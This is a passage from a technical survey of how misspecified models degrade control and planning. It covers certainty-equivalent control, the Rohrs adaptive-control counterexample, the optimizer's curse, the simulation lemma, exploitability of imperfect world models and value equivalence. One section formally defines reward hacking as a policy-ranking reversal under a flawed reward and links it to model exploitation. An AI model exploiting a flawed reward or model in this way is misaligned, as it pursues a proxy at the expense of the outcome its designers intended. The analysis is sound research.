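The model in the last row has the least accurate coefficients but produces the optimal policy, because its two errors cancel for inputs near −2x. The model in the first row has exactly the right coefficient of x, but the policy designed from it makes the loop unstable.

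In the second and third rows, the fitted model predicts as well as the true one while the data-collecting policy stays in place, so no test on such data would reveal the mistake. It can show up as soon as the policy changes. If b is assumed to be 0.3, the model fitted to data from u = −1.5x again predicts perfectly under that policy, but the new policy computed from it, about u = −3.17x, destabilises the real system. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) lists this among the lessons of adaptive control: an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so switching to the controller designed from it may cause instability.

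### A fixed error in a sensitive coefficient

A small lasting error adds to the cost in proportion to the sensitivity H. In the small system, where H = 8, a lasting error of 0.05 in the estimate of b adds about ½ × 8 × 0.05² = 0.01. Estimation error alone adds the same amount after 400 one-step trials. After 40,000 trials, estimation error adds only 0.0001, while the lasting error still adds 0.01.

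Lee and colleagues give an example with a far larger gap, using their system similar to Doyle's, in which the input acts only on the second of two states, with a coefficient of 1. The learner wrongly assumes that this coefficient is 1 + ε. It also estimates the input's effect on the first state from data. With unlimited data, least squares correctly finds no such effect, so the model's only error is the assumed coefficient. The gap is still on the order of ε²H. Since H grows without limit as σ, the sensor noise and control penalty, goes to zero, the gap for a fixed ε can become arbitrarily large.

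At σ = 0.01, an ε of one part in a thousand adds roughly 1 to the cost. In the small system, the same error in b would add about four millionths to the cost. These figures come from a second-order approximation that holds only for small errors, and a larger ε could destabilise the loop.

As Lee and colleagues note, the near-optimality of certainty equivalence with plentiful data therefore holds only with an appropriate model class.

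### A loss that grows with time

A lasting model error worsens the performance of a controller that learns while it runs at every step. A performance gap of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 after a thousand steps and 10,000 after a million. *Nonasymptotic Regret Analysis of Adaptive Linear Quadratic Control with Model Misspecification* (Lee, Rantzer and Matni, 2024) works out how this affects regret.

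Lee, Rantzer and Matni study an LQR problem in which A and B are unknown but the learner has some prior knowledge of their structure. It models the pair as a weighted sum of a few given matrices, perhaps obtained from data on related systems, and estimates only the weights, which takes less data than estimating every entry. But if the given matrices are slightly off, there may be no weights that reproduce the real system. They measure this misspecification by d, a distance between the space of systems that the given matrices can represent and the space that the correct ones can represent. This distance is zero when the two spaces coincide.

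The algorithm runs in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. At the end of each epoch, it refits the weights by least squares and computes the certainty-equivalent policy for the next epoch. If the state or the feedback gain ever exceeds a preset limit, the algorithm permanently returns to a safe initial controller.

For small enough d, the bounds on expected regret after T steps have the following form, leaving out constants that depend on the system:

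| Setting | Without misspecification | Added by misspecification |
|---|---|---|
| The learner has to keep adding test noise to identify the weights | √T log T | √d · T |
| The system's own disturbances are enough to identify them | log² T | d² · T |

Reducing d by a factor of 100 therefore shrinks the linear term by a factor of 10 in the first setting and 10,000 in the second. Part of the difference comes from the test noise. In the first setting, its variance never falls below a multiple of √d, and that noise worsens performance at every step.

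These are upper bounds, so the true loss may be smaller. Lee, Rantzer and Matni argue that a linear term is unavoidable unless the learner also corrects the given matrices. This is usually true, although the small system above shows that a wrong model can occasionally produce the best policy.

A misspecified model can still be the better choice for a long time. Learning all of A and B from scratch has regret of order √T, which is at first higher and eventually lower than the second setting's regret of order d²T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two are equal at T = 1/d⁴, so halving d makes the crossover happen sixteen times later. In the first setting, the crossover is at about T = 1/d, so halving d only doubles the time.

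Simulations of a linearised cart with a pole balanced on it showed the same pattern. The structured model had five unknown weights, compared with 20 for learning from scratch. With d at 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 and no test noise, the structured model had much lower regret than learning from scratch at first but fell behind as T grew. With test noise, it fell behind quickly even when d was only 0.05. When the matrices were learned from data on five related carts, d was about 0.20, and the early advantage again disappeared later. These runs used settings outside the theorems' strict assumptions, so they support the trends but not the exact bounds.

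As future work, Lee, Rantzer and Matni suggest that the learner estimate A and B from scratch in the background and switch to those estimates once they are more accurate than the structured model can be. More data would then remove the error, because the learner would no longer rely on the model class that caused it. Krishnan and Pasqualetti's low-order models had no such fallback and never reached optimal control, however many experiments were added.

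### The Rohrs counterexample

In the 1980s, adaptive control researchers had a well-known dispute about misspecification. An adaptive controller keeps adjusting itself while it runs. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several such algorithms stable for linear systems with unknown parameters. But the proofs required the designer to know an upper limit on the system's order and exactly how many more poles than zeros it has, which determines how gradually the output begins to respond to an input. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) calls such assumptions the "ideal case". Real systems also have fast dynamics, such as actuator lag, that designers usually leave out.

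Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed what these fast dynamics can do. Their main example is a direct method. The designer specifies how the output y should follow a reference signal r, and the controller applies

u = k_y y + k_r r.

Each of the two gains changes at a rate proportional to the tracking error times the signal that the gain multiplies. The algorithm never estimates the system's parameters.

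As far as the designer knows, the system obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u. The target is a response three times as fast, for which the right gains are k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. In this simple model, the loop is stable for every negative k_y. The real system has two additional, well-damped poles that are about 15 times as fast as the part in the model. With them, the loop's characteristic polynomial is

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y,

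and for negative k_y the loop is stable only if 31 × 259 > 229 − 458k_y, which means that k_y has to stay above about −17. The simulations started at −0.65, which looks like a comfortable margin.

Rohrs and colleagues identified two ways the loop can still fail. The first occurs when the reference signal oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. At this frequency, the fast dynamics delay the response by half a cycle, while the stability proof requires a delay of less than a quarter of a cycle. The corrections to the gains then reinforce the error. In the simulation, the oscillation and the gains grew steadily until the loop became unstable, although a fixed controller with the same gains would still have been stable. At 8 radians per second, where the delay is about 133° of a 360° cycle, the loop settled.

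The loop can become unstable in a second way, even when r is constant, if a small oscillating disturbance contaminates the measured output. The disturbance then appears both in the tracking error and in the signal that k_y multiplies. Their product generally has a nonzero average, so k_y keeps moving in one direction. In the simulation, the output seemed to have settled while k_y drifted until the loop became unstable. This happened at every disturbance frequency that Rohrs and colleagues tried, and even with a constant disturbance. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving the disturbance makes the failure take four times as long but doesn't prevent it. In this example, a longer record leaves the model error in place and also leads to instability, because the controller keeps adapting to uninformative data.

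In an earlier version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other control methods unless these problems were fixed. The milder 1985 version accepted the algorithms where a safeguard is available, such as a switch to a stable backup controller.

### The replies

In a commentary printed directly after the 1985 paper, Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but traced the drift to uninformative data. His common-sense rule was "don't fit a model to bad data." With a constant reference, the output settles at the right value whenever k_y + k_r = 0.5. The pair (−1, 1.5) satisfies this, but so does (−17, 17.5), which is at the edge of instability. All pairs on this line fit the data equally well, so any disturbance can push the gains along it. A reference signal that oscillates slowly and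 strongly enough determines both gains and stops the drift. If the designer cannot choose the reference, the controller can monitor how informative its data are, and add test signals or stop adapting when they are poor.

This explains the drift well, but it doesn't make the method safe in general. Rohrs and colleagues had already cautioned in their paper's introduction that even with informative data, the loop may tolerate only an extremely small amount of unmodelled dynamics. They also noted that the fast oscillation in their first example passes the usual test for informative data. The data has to be informative at frequencies where the simple model is accurate.

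A different answer is to limit the gains. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied first-order systems with one adapted gain and an update rule that keeps this gain within a fixed interval. They proved that all signals remain bounded, for any bounded reference, if the unmodelled dynamics belong to a certain class. The main requirement is that the loop would be stable with the gain held at the edge of the interval. The fast dynamics of the counterexample belong to this class if the interval is chosen suitably. The designer has to know roughly how fast the neglected dynamics are to choose the interval. Performance can still be poor even when all signals are bounded.

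Other results give a threshold for the unmodelled part. *Classical Discrete-Time Adaptive Control Revisited* (2017) proves that, for a certain adaptive controller, the effect of the initial state dies out exponentially and the effect of disturbances is at most proportional to their size, so the loop tolerates unmodelled dynamics if they are weak enough. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves a similar result for a certainty-equivalent controller and discusses the case in which the model is a neural network. A larger network may leave less of the system unmodelled without making the loop safer, because it can also respond more sharply to changes in its inputs, which lowers the threshold.

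Opinions differ on how completely this work settled the matter. Anderson and Dehghani, in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control*, count the counterexample among the difficulties that researchers now understand and can mitigate. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes achieving practically useful stability margins as a problem that remained open long after the early 1980s, and offers a solution for one class of linear systems. According to *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019), the guarantees are generally no longer global once the analysis includes unmodelled dynamics.

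### The conditions for a permanent gap

The control result about wrong models requires that the model class exclude the real system, that the designer keep that class however much data come in, and that the design treat the fitted model as the truth. With unlimited data, the gap then approaches that of the policy that is optimal for the limiting fit, which is above zero unless that policy is also optimal for the real system. If the limiting fit is close to the truth and the problem is smooth, the remaining gap is about half the squared error times H. If the fit is further from the truth, the gap has no general bound and the loop may be unstable.

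A method without a model would not necessarily do better. The controller in the counterexample had no model of the system, but its update rule relied on an assumption about how quickly the output responds, and the real system violated that assumption.

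## Whether the failure carries over to agents that plan in a learned world model

An AI agent that plans in a learned world model will often have a model class that excludes the real system, because no neural network reproduces a kitchen or a hospital ward exactly. But such an agent differs from a linear controller in several ways, and many of the control proofs rely on linearity. The failure may still carry over, but showing that requires a separate argument.

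### The transfer argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent picks the policy that does best in its model, as if the model were the truth.
2. The model's errors change how policies rank. An error that raised every predicted return by the same amount would be harmless.
3. The agent's search reaches policies for which these errors matter.
4. Nothing corrects the choice before it does harm.

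If all four hold, the agent runs a policy that is worse than another one it could have chosen.

In the simplest form of model-based reinforcement learning, the agent is designed to plan as if its learned model were correct. *POMRL* (2022) even gives "certainty-equivalence control" as another name for model-based reinforcement learning. Some newer methods penalise plans that rely on doubtful predictions, so agents that use them only partly rely on this assumption.

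The premises about ranking and search are harder to assess. Three relevant results concern picking the best of several estimates, how errors add up over a plan, and how a model ranks policies.

### Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

Suppose an agent compares ten policies that all have a true return of 0. Its estimate of each return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so every estimate is right on average. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, which averages 1.54 even though the policy's true return is 0. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of policies, from 0.85 for three to about 4.9 for a million.

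Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that holds for any unbiased estimates. The policy with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as the truly best policy's, and its true return is no higher. It is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the truly best policy, whose overestimate averages zero.

An agent can overestimate the policy it picks and still have picked the best one. Among ten equally good policies, the suboptimality gap is zero whichever one it picks. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, treats overestimation and wrong choice as separate problems for this reason. A gap can arise only if the policies' true returns differ. If three policies have true returns of −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time. Each mistake lowers the return by at least 1, so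 the average gap is at least 0.27. Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average overestimate at 0.54, in a correction to their original figure of 0.22.

The choice gets much worse when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose an agent can choose one well-tested policy with a return of 1, which the model predicts exactly, or any of ten untested policies with a return of 0, whose estimates have a standard deviation of 2. Each untested policy has a 31% chance of an estimate above 1. There is a 97.5% chance that at least one of the ten does, so the agent almost always picks a bad policy over the good one. A learned model is likely to produce this pattern, because it tends to be least accurate where it had the least data.

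But the errors in these examples are independent across policies, whereas a world model computes all its estimates from the same learned dynamics, so their errors can be correlated. Smith and Winkler show the effect of correlation with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The chosen option is overestimated by 0.5 on average if the errors are independent, and by zero if they always go the same way.

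The optimizer's curse is also a form of estimation error. A hundred times more data would reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 and the overestimate for ten policies from 1.54 to about 0.15. More data does not remove the error caused by misspecification. The straight line fitted to a curved payoff overrated the same action however long the record was. The curse therefore explains why a planner tends to find overrated policies, but the error that persists comes from the model class.

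### How errors add up over a plan

A world model predicts one step at a time, and the agent chains these predictions to estimate a return. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the error in that estimate.

V(π) is the expected return of policy π on the real system, V̂(π) is the return that the model predicts, and h is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds h. For simplicity, the agent knows the reward function, so only the transitions in its model can be wrong. The model error δ is the largest *total variation distance* between the predicted and real distributions of the next state, over all states and actions. This distance is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If a machine breaks down with probability 3% and the model predicts 2%, the distance is 0.01.

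In this notation, the original lemma is

|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ h(h − 1)δ.

The horizon enters twice because the model can err at every step, and each error can affect the rewards at all later steps. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the original proof lets the model misplace another δ of the probability at every step. At δ = 0.01, this adds up to more than the entire probability after 100 steps. They instead track the overlap between the predicted and the real distribution. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ is left after t steps. This gives

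|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

| Effective horizon h | Model error δ | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the original bound is useless because no return can exceed 1,000. The new bound is the best possible, since Lobel and Parr construct a system and a model whose predictions differ by exactly this much.

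The lemma compares one policy's predicted and real returns, but what matters is the loss from choosing the wrong policy. Let π* be the best policy on the real system and π̂ the best in the model. The loss splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle part is never positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The other two parts are errors in predicted returns, so the loss is at most twice the bound from the lemma.

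A small model error can halve an agent's return. In one example, a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down and nothing afterwards. On setting A it never breaks, and on setting B it breaks with a probability of 1% per step. The model swaps the two settings, so its single-step probabilities are off by at most one percentage point (δ = 0.01). With an effective horizon of 100, the agent picks B and expects a return of 100. It gets about 50, while A would have earned 100.

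Because the bound is tight, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that progress has to come from training the model with a different objective, not from a better analysis.

The lemma is hard to use for judging world models in practice because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those missing from the data, so no test on recorded data can measure it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that uses the model's average error on the recorded data but adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Searching widely for a better policy usually makes that term larger. This supports the premise that the search reaches policies for which the errors matter, though an upper bound cannot prove it.

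Total variation's other weakness is that it treats a near miss as a complete miss. If the temperature will be exactly 20 °C and the model predicts exactly 20.01 °C, the distance is 1, the largest possible value. For continuous states, *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi et al., 2018) instead measures how far probability has to be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. If each one-step prediction is off by at most Δ and each step stretches distances between states by at most a factor K, the error after n steps is at most Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹). With K = 0.9 this bound never exceeds 10Δ, but with K = 1.1 it reaches about 1,160Δ after 50 steps. So, as in control, model errors matter much less in a system that damps small differences.

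### When the model ranks two policies in the wrong order

Both the curse and the lemma concern the size of prediction errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ask about order instead. They call a pair of transition models *exploitable*, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

V(π) > V(π′) but V̂(π′) > V̂(π).

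Here one transition model is the real system and the other is the agent's world model. An agent that switched from π to π′ would raise its predicted return but lower its real return.

Their main theorem covers systems with finitely many states and actions. A transition model is *trivial* if it gives all policies in the set the same return, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies identically, ties included. If neither model is trivial, the two are not equivalent, and the set of policies contains an open subset, then the pair is exploitable. The set contains an open subset if it includes some policy whose action probabilities can all be adjusted slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.

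The proof treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are its action probabilities. At each point, the real return and the predicted return each have a gradient, the direction in which that return rises fastest. Suppose a policy has two free probabilities, p and q. The real return rises twice as fast with p as with q, while the predicted return rises twice as fast with q as with p. Raising p and lowering q by the same small amount then increases the real return and decreases the predicted one, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair.

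A direction like this exists whenever the gradients point in different directions, even exactly opposite ones. The only remaining case is that they point the same way everywhere in the open subset. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the model and the system must then rank all policies identically, because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function on a small region determines its behaviour everywhere. The theorem assumes that the two rankings differ, so this case cannot occur.

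Restricting the agent to sensible policies doesn't help. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. A separate result covers policies that may change over time.

The theorem doesn't formally apply to neural network policies when the network has fewer weights than there are action probabilities to set. Such a network can't adjust all the probabilities independently, so its policies contain no open subset. A reversed pair can still be constructed wherever some change to the weights raises the predicted return and lowers the real one.

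### What a reversed pair implies for the agent's choice

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An imperfect model can rank policies correctly. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model mixes the real transition probabilities with 30% pure chance, which gives a model error of 0.14. The model still ranks all the policies considered there correctly, though these differ only in how often they take one of two actions. The theorem assumes that the model's ranking differs somewhere from the true one. It then shows that, on a large set of policies, the model must rank some pair in the opposite order, rather than only introducing or breaking ties.

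The reversal may also be tiny. If the two gradients are almost parallel, the only directions that raise one return and lower the other are almost perpendicular to both gradients, so both returns hardly change along them. If two policies have real returns within 0.1 of the best, choosing the worse one lowers the agent's real return by at most 0.1.

The theorem shows that the model misranks some pair of policies, which does not imply that the agent chooses badly. Suppose three policies have real returns of 10, 5 and 4, and the model predicts 9, 3 and 4. The model reverses the last two, but the agent still picks the best policy. Apart from ties, a bad choice requires a reversal, because the agent must have ranked its choice above a policy that is really better. Exploitability is therefore necessary for the failure but not sufficient. The theorem supports the premise that a model's errors change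 the ranking, but not the premise that the agent's search ends at a policy where the change affects how good its choice is.

### Finite sets of policies

Many agents compare a finite number of candidates, such as ten plans. A finite set contains no open subset, so the theorem doesn't apply. Reversals can still occur, as with the machine and its two settings.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a reassuring result about rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*: for any finite set of policies, one can always find a different reward function that ranks the policies differently from the original without reversing any pair. Bhamidipaty and colleagues add a missing condition and show that the result has no counterpart for world models. Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and in each state one action earns a reward of 1. The three policies take that action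 in both states, in one state or in neither. Whatever the transition probabilities are, the policy that takes it in both states does best and the one that takes it in neither does worst.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude from this that exploitation persists even in finite sets of policies, but the example is evidence against that because it contains no reversal. The guarantee fails only because every possible world model ranks the three policies identically, so an agent could use any model, however bad, and still choose correctly. They leave open which conditions would give a general guarantee for finite sets.

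*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for an agent to choose correctly when it simulates each candidate and then scores the outcome. The agent picks the best candidate if that candidate's true value exceeds the second best's by more than twice the largest error in the predicted values. When each of the 20 simulated steps has an error of at most 0.005 and the scoring has an error of at most 0.05, the value error is at most 0.15, so the agent picks the best candidate if its lead is more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

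### Exploiting a model and hacking a reward

*Reward hacking* is the corresponding failure when the reward function is wrong. Skalse and colleagues define it with the same kind of reversal, in which one policy has a higher return than another under the true reward but a lower return under the substitute. They also proved the corresponding theorem for sets of policies with an open subset. Their proof relies on a policy's return being linear in the reward function. The return isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed the gradient argument, which covers both failures.

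Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. Suppose the model ranks two policies in the wrong order. For each policy, we can calculate the expected number of times it takes each action in each state of the real system, with later visits discounted. We then set the reward for each action in each state to the worse policy's count minus the better policy's count. On the real system, the worse policy earns a higher return under this reward, so the reward ranks the two policies in the same wrong order as the model.

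A faulty reward function can reverse an agent's preference between two policies in some cases where no faulty world model could. Suppose that pressing the left button earns 1 and pressing the right button earns 0, in every state. A wrong reward function could make the agent prefer "always right" to "always left", but an error in the world model could not, because transitions have no effect on these returns.

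### The safe horizon

The theorem counts even negligible reversals, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance ε. A model is *ε-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, one performs better by more than ε in the system and the other performs better by more than ε in the model.

If such a pair exists, the errors in the two predicted returns add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. By the tight simulation lemma, this is impossible if h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ) is at most ε. Solving for h gives the *safe horizon*

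H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

No pair of policies is ε-exploitable if the effective horizon is at most H. With ε = 1, H simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of δ = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 gives 101, so the model has to become a hundred times more accurate for the agent to plan about ten times further ahead.

The machine example shows that the formula cannot be improved in general. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, setting A earns 11 and setting B earns 11/1.1 = 10. The model swaps these two returns, so the reversal is exactly 1. With a slightly longer horizon, the reversal would exceed 1.

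The trade-off between error and horizon is unfavourable partly because the tolerated loss is fixed at 1. That loss is 9% of the largest possible return at a horizon of 11 but only 1% at a horizon of 101. If the designer instead tolerates a loss of 10% of the largest possible return, the condition becomes h ≤ 1 + 1/(9δ). The longest allowed horizon is then about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 1,112 steps for an error of 0.0001.

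The guarantee only rules out cases in which one policy is better by more than ε in the model and the other is better by more than ε in the real system. A policy could still be slightly better in the model and much worse in reality. The three-part split of the loss covers this case. Within the safe horizon, each value error is at most ε, so the agent loses at most 2ε.

In practice, the formula is likely to be very pessimistic. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare it with actual reversals in small systems with an effective horizon of 10. In one system, with a model error of 0.64, the largest reversal was 4.35, while the formula's upper limit was 8.52. In another, with an error of 0.81, the reversal was only 0.66, while the limit was 8.79. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, a single unfamiliar situation that the model gets completely wrong sets δ to 1. With ε = 1, the safe horizon is then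 two steps.

The safe horizon is also not necessarily the best one. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with an estimated model can do better by planning with a shorter horizon than the task's own. But a short horizon makes an agent ignore delayed rewards. At an effective horizon of 11, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, compared with about 60% at a horizon of 100. The safe horizon therefore limits reversals under the shortened objective, but not how much the agent loses on a long task by ignoring the later steps.

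### Replanning, retraining and larger models

The controllers in the earlier sections already replanned frequently, so frequent replanning doesn't set a modern agent apart from them. In the small linear system with the unknown coefficient b, the policy computed a new input from the measured state at every step, and a bad enough estimate of b still made the loop unstable. New observations correct the agent's information about the system's current state, but not a wrong prediction of what an action will do. The agent with the two-setting machine can check at every step that the machine is running, and it will still choose setting B again. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) extends the simulation lemma to policies that depend on the entire history, so the bound also covers agents that adapt to what they observe.

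Replanning does let an agent make short plans, which limits how far errors can accumulate. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon on four simulated control tasks was 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than with the standard setting. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a simulated two-link pendulum, and suggests short plans and constant replanning as the likely reason. This is evidence that the model didn't badly overrate the chosen policy on this task, but it could still have underrated a better one.

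A more serious objection is that retraining the model on new data can correct the agent's choice. When the agent tries an overrated policy, the new data show that its return is lower than estimated. In the earlier example with ten untested policies, about three have an estimate above 1 on average. If one trial reveals a policy's true return, the agent will try about three bad policies and then settle on the good one. An underrated policy gets no such correction unless the agent tries it.

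Retraining helps less when those trials do lasting damage. On setting B, the machine runs for 100 steps on average before it breaks. If somebody repairs it each time, the agent can observe enough breakdowns to correct its model, but if the first breakdown is final, the agent observes it too late to use it. When the model class excludes the real system, retraining can remove the error that caused one bad choice, but the next fit still comes from that class and may be wrong somewhere else.

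Large nonlinear models can represent far more systems than a linear one, so misspecification should be less of a problem. But they can also be wrong in more ways where there is no data. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that methods that follow the model's gradients can be very efficient but are also more vulnerable to its errors. A model that is good enough for comparing ten hand-written plans may therefore fail under an optimiser that adjusts every action. Whether a larger model makes the agent safer depends on how much the search grows with it.

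### Which parts of the control result carry over

The core of the control result is that more data of the same kind may never close the gap when the model class is wrong. This does not depend on linearity, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a straight line, provided that training converges.

The square law carries over only in special cases. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that the underlying argument works for any twice-differentiable cost. But even for linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues prove the law only for parameter errors below 1/(256‖P‖⁵), which is about 0.0001 when ‖P‖, the measure of how hard the system is to control, equals 2. The best policy also has to change smoothly with the model. According to Wang and colleagues, it is enough that the real system has a single best policy and that the cost curves upwards in every direction around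 it. A learned world model isn't guaranteed to have errors that small, and its parameters may have no true values from which to measure error.

When an agent chooses between distinct plans, its worst possible loss is proportional to its estimation error, rather than to the square of the error as in the control results. Suppose it compares two routes and its estimate for each is off by at most e minutes. If the true times differ by more than 2e, it picks the faster route and loses nothing. Otherwise it can lose up to 2e. Small errors can therefore do no harm, or more harm than the control results suggest, depending on how close the plans are in true value.

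Stability has no direct counterpart in these results. A linear controller with a wrong model can have an unlimited control cost, but with rewards between 0 and 1 no agent can lose more than h. Even a loss within this limit could represent a wrecked machine. Discounting can also hide an instability, because at γ = 0.99 damage after 1,000 steps counts for less than one ten-thousandth of its size. An agent could therefore choose a policy that slowly drifts towards failure even if its model predicted the drift correctly. A separate analysis of the agent and its environment would have to establish the gain margins and the limits on parameter error that guarantee a stable loop.

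The control result is therefore a warning that the same failure can happen to these agents, but its formulas for the size of the loss don't carry over. For a particular agent, the outcome depends mostly on whether the model misranks policies that the search actually reaches, and whether a correction comes in time. We can't settle either point by showing that the model's average prediction error is low, or by proving that it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

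## Which model errors change the choice of policy

Whether a wrong model leads to a bad policy depends on which predictions are wrong as well as how wrong they are. Reinforcement learning researchers and control engineers have both concluded that designers should fit a model with its use in mind. This is hard because the use is often unclear until the model exists.

### Accuracy and adequacy

A model is *accurate for prediction* in some set of situations if its predictions there are close to what happens. It is *adequate for a decision* if the policy computed from it has a suboptimality gap that is zero or below some tolerance.

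Suppose a heating controller has to decide in the evening whether to preheat a house. Preheating incurs a loss of 3 and keeps the house warm enough. Without it, the temperature will fall to 16.9 °C by morning, and anything below 17 °C incurs a loss of 10 for discomfort. One model predicts 17.1 °C, so the controller doesn't preheat and the loss is 10. A much cruder model predicts 12 °C, so the controller preheats and the loss is 3, the lowest possible. Only the cruder model is adequate for this decision, even though its prediction is off by 4.9 °C and the other model's by only 0.2 °C.

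The ranking of the two models reverses on a milder night. If the temperature will fall only to 17.5 °C and both models make the same errors as before, the accurate model leads to a cost of 0 and the crude one to an unnecessary cost of 3. An error affects the choice of action when it moves a prediction across the point where the best action changes.

Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, studied learners whose reward models cannot represent the true rewards. They found that, under fairly general conditions, simple algorithms can still learn the best policy even when the reward model is far off. One such algorithm is ε-greedy, which usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally a random one. In worst-case results for the same kind of problem, losses grow in proportion to time.

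### Value equivalence

Many planning algorithms use a model for only one calculation. Given a function v that scores each state, they compute

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)],

the expected reward for the next action of policy π plus the discounted score of the next state s′. Repeating this update makes v converge to the *value function* of π, which gives the expected return from each state.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. A planner that needs only these updates gets the same results from either model.

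Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10. A model that always predicts a third state C, with v(C) = 5, gives the same update, because the expected value is 5 in both cases. Planning with v therefore doesn't suffer, even though the model's total variation distance from the true distribution is 1, the largest possible. If the planner switches to a function that scores C at 8 and A and B as before, the model gives an expected value of 8 when the correct value is still 5.

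Every policy or function that the designer adds to the sets can rule out more models. Suppose a system has 10 states and 4 actions, and the designer includes four policies, each of which always takes a different action. These four are enough to cover all policies. A bound that Grimm and colleagues prove then limits the space of value-equivalent transition models to at most 400 − 40k dimensions, where k is the number of linearly independent functions. With 10 such functions, only the true model remains. A model that is value equivalent for all policies and functions is therefore perfectly accurate, and the designer can use a less accurate model only by leaving some policies or functions out.

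Ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting may miss an exactly value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one, because it compromises between all possible uses of the model. Grimm and colleagues trained models of limited capacity on data from random actions in two small grid tasks and a simulated pole-balancing task. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies than maximum likelihood, especially when capacity was tight.

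But a designer rarely knows in advance which functions the planner will need. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require only that the model give each policy in a set its correct value function. If it does so for every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that takes a fixed action in each state, then the best policy in the model is also the best in the real system. Many models can meet this condition, because they may predict anything about features that affect no policy's value, such as the background of an image. No such model is exploitable within the set of deterministic policies, because it predicts all their returns correctly.

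The guarantee holds despite errors in irrelevant details, but it requires the model to have the right value for every deterministic policy, including those nobody has tried. If the value of even one policy is wrong, that policy may be the only optimal one, and the model may undervalue it. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, or about a million.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, uses a model trained for value. It converts what it observes into an internal state and learns how actions change that state. The training compares predicted rewards, values and action choices with their targets, but doesn't require the internal state to reproduce the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training objective is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. Modifying MuZero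 based on this analysis slightly improved its Atari results.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) cites an analysis that found MuZero's model accurate on its training trajectories but poor at generalising to unfamiliar policies. MuZero's strong play therefore doesn't show that its model is adequate for all policies, and poor generalisation is a serious weakness in a planner meant to find new ones.

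### The same total error in different places

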